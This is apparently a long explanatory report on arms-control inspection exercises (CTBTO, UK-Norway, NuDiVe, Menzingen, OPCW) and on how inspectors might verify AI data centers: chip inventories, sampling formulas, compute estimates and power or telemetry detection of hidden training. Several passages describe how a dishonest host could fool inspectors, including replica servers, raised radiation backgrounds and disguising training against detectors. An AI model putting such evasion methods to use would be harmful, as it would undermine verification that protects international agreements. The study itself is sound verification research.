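The CTBTO's large exercises include a team that plays the inspected state, because inspectors need an opponent to practice disputes over access. They can learn from a manual that the state may close part of the inspection area, but reading it does not prepare them very well for an official who closes the part they most want to see, gives a reason they cannot check and is willing to argue about it for hours.

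That team's strongest tool under managed access is the restricted-access site, an area of up to four square kilometers that the state may declare off-limits to inspectors. This is only 0.4 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. But the inspectors in Jordan used their more sophisticated equipment on patches the size of a soccer field, and one restricted site could hold over 500 of those.

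### Arcania closes a square

From the first day of the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, the inspectors wanted to enter an area that their fictional hosts had declared off-limits. Arcania said it was still clearing unexploded shells from an old firing range there. The area also lay in a no-fly zone, so the inspectors could not look at it from above. Arms Control Today describes what happened after two weeks of waiting:

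1. On 15 September, Arcania announced that it had finished clearing the shells and let the inspectors in. It also declared a restricted-access site of two by two kilometers, citing national security.
2. John Walker, who played the head of Arcania's delegation, added restrictions outside the square. They included a 500-meter limit around three of its sides and a list of permitted routes.
3. Wang Jun, the leader of the inspection team, accepted the square but not the additions. He argued that the inspected state could not decide where inspectors went outside the site.
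4. Walker cited strict orders from his defense department and told him, "Take it or leave it!"
5. Wang chose to leave and announced that the team would pack up the next day.
6. That evening, Wang discussed the stalemate by teleconference with the organization's simulated director-general. In a closed meeting, he then proposed an extra flight over the site with gamma radiation detectors, and Walker agreed.

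Wang's threat had some force because inspectors report how much access they received. If they had left, Arcania would have had to explain an unfinished inspection to 51 governments. But a guilty government might have welcomed their departure. Both men knew the organization was unlikely to let such an expensive exercise end a week early over a quarrel, so neither the ultimatum nor the threat was entirely believable.

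The compromise kept the inspection going but could not settle much. Gamma detectors pick up radioactivity near the surface, where a well-contained underground explosion may leave none. Arcania also risked little by agreeing to the flight, because it was hiding preparations for a test and had not yet exploded anything. Wang had to press for several more days before Walker invited him into the closed site, and even there Walker kept him away from the suspicious tent and trailer.

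Other disputes exposed gaps in the rules, such as whether inspectors who accidentally record something outside their mandate must delete everything from that mission or only the extra information. Some states also want to forbid satellite navigation because it would let inspectors pinpoint sensitive sites. The inspectors in Kazakhstan used it throughout without trouble, which suggests this restriction is unnecessary.

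### A broken cap and a closed quarry

During the 2014 exercise in Jordan, an inspector was collecting dust by wiping a pipe on the hill above the locked door when the pipe's cap came off in his hand. Mackby reports that the inspector should have asked permission before wiping anything. The senior representative of the Maridian hosts demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again and suggested that the inspector might have to leave. The inspector replied that the hinge was broken and that he was surprised too.

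The timing was bad for the inspectors, who wanted to bring two large machines for making holes in the ground to their main sites the next day. The Maridian representative said that permission for this usually took three weeks, and that landowners at another location did not want inspectors on their land. A real host could use such a mistake in the same way to slow down a search that was getting too close. The team leader told his colleagues that Maridia seemed to want them gone, so they should start using their more intrusive techniques.

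When the hosts saw how interested the inspectors were in the old quarry, they quickly declared a restricted-access site there too, citing security risks. But the machines began work at the quarry after a few days. Either the restricted site did not cover the whole quarry or Maridia allowed access after all.

A three-week delay would have left about two thirds of the argon-37 but only about 6 percent of the xenon-133. Inspectors therefore have to know which delays they can accept and which would destroy the evidence. A host who knows how fast each gas decays can use that knowledge to choose what to obstruct.

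The two exercises may also have taught inspectors to assume that hosts close sites to hide nuclear testing. The closed site in Kazakhstan contained the half-prepared test that the host was hiding, and the one in Jordan contained the imaginary explosion. Real governments have plenty of other secrets, so future scenarios should include restricted sites that have nothing to do with nuclear testing.

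### Taking apart a bomb that nobody may see

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead must confirm that the host has taken the weapon apart without learning how it works. This secrecy is partly a legal requirement, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Several groups of states have held exercises on this task and on the related one of confirming that a site contains no warheads.

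| Exercise | Players | Claim to be confirmed | What the hosts protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-Norway, Norway, 2008–2009 | Norway as host, the United Kingdom as inspector | The host has dismantled one bomb | The bomb's design and the layout of the weapons plant |
| NuDiVe, Germany, 2022 | Experts from 11 countries, divided into two teams | The host has dismantled one warhead and diverted none of its nuclear material | The warhead's design |
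| Menzingen, Switzerland, 2023 | Six inspectors, six hosts and six observers | No nuclear weapons are stored at a military site | Equipment in some of the buildings |

The United Kingdom and Norway swapped roles in a dismantlement exercise to avoid revealing real secrets. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed "Kingdom of Torland", and the United Kingdom played the "Republic of Luvania". The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a working paper by the two governments, describes how Torland invited Luvanian inspectors to watch it dismantle a bomb called Odin, which contained a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The inspectors visited the mock weapons laboratory in December 2008 to agree on procedures and returned in June 2009 for the dismantling.

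Torland controlled almost everything the inspectors did. They had to hand over phones and watches, change clothes (in theory) and pass a metal detector. Guards escorted them past covered objects. The inspectors could write only in numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read. Torland's staff took every measurement inside the plant with their own equipment while the inspectors watched.

The two countries had jointly built an "information barrier" to check the sealed containers. A gamma-ray detector took a reading, and an electronic unit compared it with the declared material. The unit showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if there was too little or none, then deleted the data. Each side had reason to distrust the device, since it might record secrets or give a false green light. The designers therefore used simple parts that the host could swap on request,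 so that the inspectors could examine the originals.

The light was green all four times. The inspectors also put glitter in the glue on the seals and compared photographs of the random patterns to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. They concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process, and Torland was satisfied that it had kept its secrets.

But nobody could confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb in the first place. A green light showed that a container held the right material, and the seals showed that it was the same container. A host could have passed both checks with a lump of plutonium in a box and kept the real bomb. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem" and did not solve it. They planned to make the barrier also check the grade and mass of the plutonium, but thought that even then it could show only that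 an object was consistent with being a weapon.

Both teams also seem to have been too confident, since they missed weaknesses that a more determined opponent might have used. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors could barely seal the vehicles. The inspectors also did not test whether the host's equipment was genuine. The participants later identified several moments when the host could have cheated. At other times, the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could have taken measurements without supervision.

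The United States and the United Kingdom, which both have nuclear weapons, held a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011. According to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), the fictional countries of Tachonia and Avalonia first negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it. They still quarreled over equipment checks. A summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* explains that the monitors did not expect to have to justify their checks, while the hosts expected an equal say because a botched check could make them look guilty. Trust broke down because the monitors found the hosts' questions controlling and the hosts took the monitors' refusal to answer as a sign of bad faith.

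### An inspection that failed without any cheating

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of about 25 countries, has held two Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercises, known as NuDiVe, at a research center in Jülich, Germany. France and Germany organized both. The French team told NTI, an American organization that helps lead the partnership, that it chose the dismantling step because concerns about secrecy are greatest at that point and inspectors must temporarily lose track of the weapon.

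After the 2019 exercise, the partnership judged multilateral verification possible but challenging. The second exercise, in April 2022, used more advanced equipment but had a less reassuring result. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes the scenario, in which a fictional state called Ipindovia agreed to halve its arsenal of 1,000 warheads. The mock warhead contained californium and barium, which gave off radiation similar to that of about 50 grams of plutonium. One new instrument could record an object's radiation pattern and later confirm that it was measuring the same object, without showing the pattern to the inspectors.

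On the fourth day, the hosts took the warhead apart while the inspectors waited outside. The procedure required the teams to seal the container with the nuclear material immediately, in a room the inspectors had already checked, but they dealt with the other containers first. The hosts then suggested sealing the container with the nuclear material in the equipment room, because they mistakenly thought they needed a terminal there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their leader, and the open container went into a room that nobody had searched for hidden radioactive material. At times, only one inspector was watching. One of the two cameras in the room froze for a few minutes, the sealing terminal failed, and the hosts brought in a replacement that nobody had authenticated.

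The inspectors reviewed the footage and could not rule out that somebody had removed material, so they refused to confirm that the dismantling was done without diversion. The hosts seemed surprised and remained certain that nothing could have gone missing. They admitted they were partly to blame and should have practiced the procedures more. Pandemic restrictions had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and several participants called themselves novices.

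NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, written a few months later, presents both exercises as a success and leaves out the inspectors' refusal. The refusal is encouraging, because a team that signed anyway would have been useless as a safeguard. But the outcome also shows how little an inspection can establish about guilt. Inspectors may be unable to confirm a claim because the host cheated or because the host was clumsy, and here they could not tell which.

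The evaluators in 2019 recommended giving players more flexibility. After the improvised sealing of 2022, the evaluators wanted everyone to follow the procedures strictly and suggested appointing a controller who could step in. A controller would probably have prevented the mistake, but then the players would not have learned how easy it was to make.

### The empty container at Menzingen

UNIDIR tried to avoid the secrets of warhead design altogether by having inspectors confirm that weapons were absent. On 8 March 2023, its inspectors visited a former Swiss air defense base with 32 concrete bunkers near Menzingen. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the exercise's imaginary treaty, which required states to remove all nuclear weapons from stores near the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. The inspectors did not need to know how many weapons existed, where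 they had gone or what was inside them.

The script required the hosts to refuse access to certain buildings. When they would not open a bunker that was missing from the site map, the inspectors measured its door and photographed it with an instant camera that could not connect to the internet. The door looked the same as those of the declared storage bunkers. The inspectors put this in their report, which in a real inspection they would have sent to a commission of the treaty's members. This let them record the dispute without having to settle it on site.

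The hosts could also cover sensitive objects. In one bunker, they pushed in the sides of a tarpaulin to show that a warhead could not fit underneath. Elsewhere, inspectors lifted one end of a container to judge its weight and asked the hosts to tap on it, and it sounded hollow. These simple checks worked surprisingly well and revealed almost nothing else about the objects.

The radiation measurements were less reliable. The inspectors first counted neutrons outside a bunker, then near a container inside it. They would report an anomaly if the count near the container exceeded *B* + 4√*B*, where *B* was the background count. Random variation should rarely produce a count that high. Their threshold was 28 counts, which implies a background of about 13. They measured 45 counts near one container, so they reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons.

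The container was empty, but the organizers had put a neutron source in the bunker next door, and some of its neutrons had probably come through. After the organizers removed the sources, the inspectors measured only 1.5 counts in the same place. They could have avoided the false alarm by moving the container out and measuring the background inside the bunker, but the procedure did not allow this. A dishonest host could exploit the same formula by hiding a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement and removing it afterwards. This would raise the threshold, so a real weapon might go undetected.

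Podvig concludes that inspectors should have the right to enter every building on the site, including those the host calls unsuitable for weapons, as long as the host can cover sensitive equipment so that wider access need not reveal more secrets. He also observes that inspections rarely uncover violations directly and that a refusal to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of one. Refusal is harder to interpret this way where the treaty allows it. Inspectors could then look at whether the host offers or accepts another way to answer their question, as Arcania did with the flight.

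### Rehearsals at chemical plants

Chemical inspectors also have to check plants without learning trade secrets. In a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation, they would have at most 84 hours on site unless the inspected state agreed to an extension. A delay of a few days, like Maridia's, could use up all of that time.

The OPCW also holds mock routine inspections, in which the plant has declared its work and both sides know what to expect. At an operating plant in Malaysia, officials from member states played the inspectors, reviewing the plant's declarations and dealing with its staff, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. The officials could learn what inspectors need and which requests they might satisfy without revealing a process. Rehearsing a routine visit is poor practice for a challenge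 inspection, though, because nobody at the plant is accused of a violation.

### A host with nothing to lose

People who play the host have no real secrets to protect. If a Norwegian player had let slip something about the Odin bomb, no weapon design would have leaked and nobody would have gone to prison. A real official would probably refuse more requests and take longer over each. In the exercises, Maridia's hosts let the drilling machines in after a few days, and the inspectors called Torland's cooperation "exemplary".

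Organizers can make up for some of this by recruiting experienced officials, keeping the teams apart and giving each its own instructions. In Kazakhstan, the two teams ate at different times, and the Arcanians wrote a national anthem, which the inspectors reluctantly sang at a barbecue. Players can evidently become loyal to an invented country. Inspectors in the UK-Norway exercise also felt some real pressure once they realized that outsiders would examine their conclusions.

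But loyal players still cannot show whether secrets would be safe. In the UK-Norway exercise, Torland's team judged that it had revealed nothing sensitive, even though participants had noted that harmless details may become sensitive when combined. Organizers could test this more directly by giving the host an invented secret, such as the mass of plutonium in the bomb, and asking the inspectors afterwards to guess it from everything they had seen. If the inspectors guessed much better than outsiders, the protection would have failed. Organizers could use the same test for a trade secret at a chemical plant or an AI company.

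### Teaching hosts, and perhaps cheats

Exercises also let governments study the inspectors. In 2014, eight states were keeping the test ban treaty out of force by not ratifying it. The five that had signed it (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States) took part in the exercise in Jordan. Their experts could see how quickly a team narrows its search, which clues attract its attention and how long it will tolerate a delay, all of which would be useful to a government planning a secret test.

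A government involved in an exercise could learn some of the same things elsewhere. The treaty lists the permitted techniques. In Jordan, the hosts checked the inspectors' equipment, received half of each environmental sample and reviewed the data with the inspectors, and the host of a real inspection would probably see much of this too. An exercise mainly adds experience of the inspectors' judgment, such as which sites they drop first. The CTBTO could protect some of this by varying its scenarios and keeping the inspectors' internal discussions confidential, but governments still have to see that inspectors are competent if inspections are to deter them.

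A stronger reply is that honest hosts also need the training. The hosts in Jülich caused much of the confusion that left their own country under suspicion. Torland had too few people to escort and help the inspectors at the same time, and the two governments concluded that host staff must be "well drilled". A government that has never practiced may refuse so much access that it looks guilty, or may reveal a secret by allowing too much.

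Some governments already prepare for this. CBRNE Central reports that the OPCW and Qatar held a course in Doha for the officials who escort chemical inspectors. China staged a mock inspection with companies in Xinjiang, following the OPCW's procedures and using English as the inspectors' working language. According to China's report on its implementation of the chemical weapons treaty, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, the exercise trained the teams and identified problems. For warhead inspections, *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022) presents a digital version of NuDiVe. Hosts could use it to practice sealing a container until they got it right, but they would still need to practice in a real room to find out that seals peel off the paint.

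## What an AI inspector would have to do at a data center

The job of an AI inspector so far exists only in proposals and in a few related practices, such as export control checks. A large AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips, mounted several to a server. Developers use the chips to train new models and to run finished models for customers (inference). The proposed limits mostly concern training, but the same chips do both, so an inspector who has found every chip in its declared place still does not know what the chips have been computing.

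*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that inspectors should be able to detect: an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run, such as one that uses more computing than the agreement allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the developer trained the declared models as claimed, whether those models meet the rules, for instance by passing a safety test, whether the known data centers ran any other large jobs, and whether there are undeclared data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

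These studies and newer ones suggest eight main tasks. The skills in the table are an inference from what each task involves.

| Task | Skills | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | Recognizing chip and server models, random sampling | Works now |
| Check seals and serial numbers | Spotting moved labels, replicas and tampering | Works now, though good forgeries may pass |
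| Map the network | Tracing cables, reading the settings of network switches | Mapping works now; recording all traffic is still research |
| Read power and cooling data | Electrical engineering, signal analysis | Rough totals work now; recognizing training is still research |
| Check usage logs | Computer forensics | Operators' own logs exist now; tamper-proof logs are still research |
| Re-run samples of declared training | Machine learning engineering | Still research |
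| Interview staff | Interviewing, and enough AI knowledge to notice a wrong answer | Works now, with unknown reliability |
| Look for undeclared sites | Reading satellite images, power records and trade data | Works now for large sites |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including the three above. Seven include inspectors on site, but only three include re-running declared work. Visits are popular partly because they require no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as currently deployable, though labor-intensive. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level adds destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect active deception, and the scale's creators did not yet consider that level feasible. Inspectors could therefore start work now, but they could not count on catching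 someone determined to cheat.

### Checking that the chips are there

An inspection begins with a list of hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report is modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. Krawec rates it as hardly feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

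The closest existing practice is the checking of exported chips. American officials and manufacturers' auditors sometimes visit foreign buyers to see whether the chips are still there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate these visits as highly effective but expensive and invasive. They recommend the following procedure:

1. Before the visit, the company sends its export license, serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the people who will guide the inspectors.
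2. On arrival, the inspectors check the guides' credentials. They then count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list.
3. They probe the equipment to make sure it works and examine labels for signs of tampering.
4. They take photographs that record the time and place.
5. They report what they checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

A criminal case shows why inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the accused put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been, to deceive the manufacturer's own auditors. Before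 an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to replicas and boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant is also accused in the indictment of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. One of the three defendants, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

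If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only serial numbers might have found that they all matched. Switching on a server would have exposed the fraud, although a warehouse may not have the power and cooling to run one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for screening. Inspectors would then authenticate some chips through a secret key that the manufacturer built into them. Alternatively, officials could select chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, where staff would still have to recognize a fake.

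### How many servers to open

Inspectors could not open every server in a large data center, just as IAEA inspectors cannot measure every container of uranium. IAEA (1982), a volume of the agency's manual on safeguards statistics, treats an inspected item in the simplest kind of check as either defective or not. Inspectors can then calculate how many items to check with a standard approximation:

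n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/M))

Here N is the number of servers on the list, M is the number of altered servers that inspectors want to be able to detect, β is the risk they accept of missing all of them, and n is the number of randomly chosen servers they must inspect. Each altered server has a probability of n/N of being in the sample, so it is missed with probability 1 − n/N. The probability that all M are missed is about (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

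Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers are altered and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (β = 0.05). The approximate calculation gives a sample of about 295 servers, and the exact one gives 294. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method never saves the IAEA more than three samples in the cases that matter for safeguards.

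This assumes that inspectors recognize every altered server they open. If they recognize only half, each altered server goes undetected with probability 1 − n/(2N), and they have to inspect twice as many servers for the same chance of detection.

| Altered servers among 10,000 | Inspections needed if inspectors recognize all of them | Inspections needed if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
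| 100 | 295 | 590 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 5,180 |

The difference measures the value of training. If two inspectors need ten minutes for each server, checking 295 extra servers would take them about 49 hours. A team that does not know its weakness would stop after the first 295, and its chance of finding an altered server would be about 77 percent instead of 95 percent.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that an inspector's chance of spotting one replica is independent of the chance of spotting another. Replicas from one workshop probably all have the same flaws, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest, and opening more servers would not help. The alleged smugglers used so many replicas that a random sample would easily have included one. If a fifth of the servers in a warehouse are fake, 14 random checks have a better than 95 percent chance of including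 a fake. Recognizing it is harder, and inspectors can practice that with a few real servers and a few good fakes.

How much risk of failure to accept is a political choice. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate, rather than a seismologist's estimate.

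### From chips to operations

Inspectors who know how many chips a data center has can estimate how much training it could do. Training is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips achieve (utilization) and the time in seconds.

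Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run them at 40 percent utilization for 30 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Wasil and colleagues give about the same figure for the most powerful systems of 2024. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set hard limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The run in the example would be ten times the lowest limit and 1 percent of the highest.

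Inspectors can count the chips, look up their speed and check the dates against electricity bills. Utilization is harder to check because there is no object to count. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the operator reports 20 percent utilization. The declared run then comes to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the limit. If utilization was actually 40 percent, the run used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP and broke the limit, even though the declared chips, serial numbers and dates were all correct.

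Even without deception, uncertainty about utilization leaves a similar gap. If inspectors know the utilization only to within five percentage points, they cannot account for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Over a year, that adds up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a secret run above the limit. Inspectors would also have to know which number format the developer used, because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

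Electricity use can help, but chips may also draw a lot of power while they wait for data. Inspectors need to be able to predict the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster design, and the power use that goes with it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, a calculation like the one above gives an upper bound on what a data center could have done and only a rough estimate of what it did.

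The calculation also helps inspectors decide how many servers to open. According to Krieger and Burr, the IAEA bases its sample sizes on the number of defective items that would add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. For AI, the equivalent is the number of missing servers that could carry out a forbidden run elsewhere. If each server holds eight chips, 100 servers would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is the limit and inspectors visit yearly, they would therefore need to check about 295 of every 10,000 servers. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten missing servers could break it, and inspectors would have to check about 2,590.

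### Measuring the work itself

The simplest measurement is the site's total power draw. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips, a widely used NVIDIA model, draws about 10 megawatts. If the meter shows 15, an inspector should ask what else is running. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling records should agree with the power records, and an operator who falsifies one set would have to falsify the other.

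Power readings might also reveal the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of eight ways to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously was effective, and over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, this disguise also made training need 93 to 267 percent more computing, which other checks might reveal. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other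 equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on a single real chip. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the current pattern of the declared work and flagged departures from it. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. With a sensor on each of 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

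The method also depends on a reference recording that no one has tampered with. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The software then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on declared work. Checking the alarm with an ordinary training run did not expose the problem, because the software still flagged that run. An inspector would therefore have to control the chip while making the reference recording, which takes more knowledge of software than clamping on a sensor.

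Chips can train a large model together only if fast connections link them, so an inspector can trace the cables and compare them with the declared network layout. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would intercept every link between a data center and the outside world and create short digital fingerprints of the traffic. A secure cluster would later check the fingerprints and the original data without showing the data to the inspectors. A single overlooked cable could defeat this, so someone would have to search the building for unmonitored cables. An operator could also hide data in ordinary-looking requests.

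Logs would make an inspector's work easier if inspectors could trust them. Wasil and colleagues thought that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training at all, but they also listed doctored logs as an obvious way to cheat. For now, inspectors could check an operator's logs for contradictions with power records, network traffic and staff schedules.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer would provide the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages. The inspectors would pick a segment, run it again on computers that both sides trust and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about three days at 40 percent utilization. But if an operator had falsified 10 of 1,000 segments, then by the sampling formula inspectors would have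 to repeat 259 segments for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false one, which would take the same chips about two and a half months. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool this method. A successful repeat would show that the declared run was real, but the operator may have done another run as well.

The data and code for such a check are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Even an inventory can be sensitive. Daley points out that a rival could learn from chip counts, network layouts and usage figures how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Hosts would probably insist on some form of managed access, as they do in nuclear inspections, and each restriction would leave inspectors less certain.

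### Asking people and finding other sites

Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and think they have good precedents, but their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person conversations, partly because an employer could otherwise stop whistleblowers from contacting inspectors. A good interviewer would need to know the subject. If an engineer said that the chips were idle in March, only an inspector who had read the power records would know to ask why the cooling ran at full capacity.

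Undeclared sites are a bigger problem, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find most data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-type chips, by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. These figures come from a single analysis, which used public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. A government that tried to hide a site could probably conceal one above 10 megawatts.

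Whether small sites matter depends on the limit. At the speed and utilization used above, a hidden cluster would need the following times:

| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years |

A site too small for satellites to find could break the agreement in a month if the limit were 10²⁴, but would hardly be a threat if it were 10²⁷. Sales records could narrow the search. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in one database, researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million, enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000, would remain unaccounted for after further work.

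Visits to declared sites can help a little in finding undeclared computing. An inspector might notice a power line that supplies more than the declared building needs, or delivery records for servers that are not in any rack. An inspector who had seen many normal data centers would be better at interpreting such clues.

### Chips that report on themselves

If chips could report their location and activity, an agreement might need far fewer inspectors. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. Software can check every chip every day, whereas an inspector opens a few hundred servers a year. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chips could require a digital license to keep working, which would also reduce the need for people on site.

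Location checks are the most advanced example. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds cannot be more than 500 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald report that developing the software would cost less than $1 million and running the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. NVIDIA has confirmed that it is working on a version. But the method does not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, and an attacker who took over a trusted server could falsify the results.

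Monitoring what chips compute is much further off. Baker and colleagues describe unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including from suppliers that other states do not trust. Millions of chips already in use lack the necessary features, and their owners might have to replace them. Until these problems are solved, inspectors have to rely on physical access. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors start with continuous access to the chips, and the operator has to switch off any hardware whose activity they cannot verify.

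Data centers would still need inspectors even if chips had built-in monitoring. Baker (2023) favored such monitoring in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but noted that somebody would presumably still have to inspect the chips to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact. The case for relying mainly on inspectors is therefore stronger for the first years of an agreement. Later, fewer inspectors might be enough, but they would need rarer skills, because telling a modified chip from a genuine one is harder than reading a serial number.

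### What site visits cannot settle

Even excellent inspectors could arrive too late, because the 30-day run in the example could begin and end between two quarterly visits. By the time they found traces of it, the developer could have copied the finished model to another country. Daley argues that monitoring has to continue during training, because other states get no warning if they learn of a run only afterwards.

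A developer could also split a run across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers would need monitoring too. An inspector at one of them might see only a modest, permitted amount of activity. The inspectorate would therefore have to add up the results from all the sites, some of which might be in countries outside the agreement.

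A finished model can also become more capable without further training if its owner lets it compute for longer before it answers, and a limit on training does not cover this. Inspectors could measure how much inference a data center does, but an operator with millions of customers has a good reason to do a lot of it.

More efficient algorithms are the hardest case. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given ability, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what previously took 10²⁵. The developer stays within the limit, and inspectors correctly report that it has complied. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules against certain research and suggests that inspectors could review the code and data of declared training runs for forbidden methods. If an agreement restricted AI-generated training data, for example, they could scan the data with software that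 recognizes AI-generated text. But they could not rule out that researchers had developed a better algorithm at a secret site. States could respond by lowering the limit, but smaller hidden clusters could then break it, and inspectors would have to open more servers at every declared site.

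## How a simulated data-center inspection could work

As of December 2026, no government, institute or company appears to have held a full simulated inspection of an AI data center. Researchers have tested individual methods against deliberate cheating, two small companies are building pilot systems, and nuclear experts have held tabletop exercises whose format would also suit AI. This work and the test ban exercises provide most of what organizers would need for a first attempt.

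### What people have tried so far

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) both disguised model training and tried to detect it. Their software used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to classify whether a chip was training a model. In each of five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the software to recognize them. They made 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip.

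The software classified 98.2 percent of the 30-second recordings correctly and raised a false alarm on about 3 percent of those that contained no training. When training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6 percent, even with disguises that were new to it. It caught only 43 to 87 percent when an attacker who had studied its inner workings used new disguises. All these figures assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings, but *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a blog post about the study, points out that an operator can do so on today's chips.

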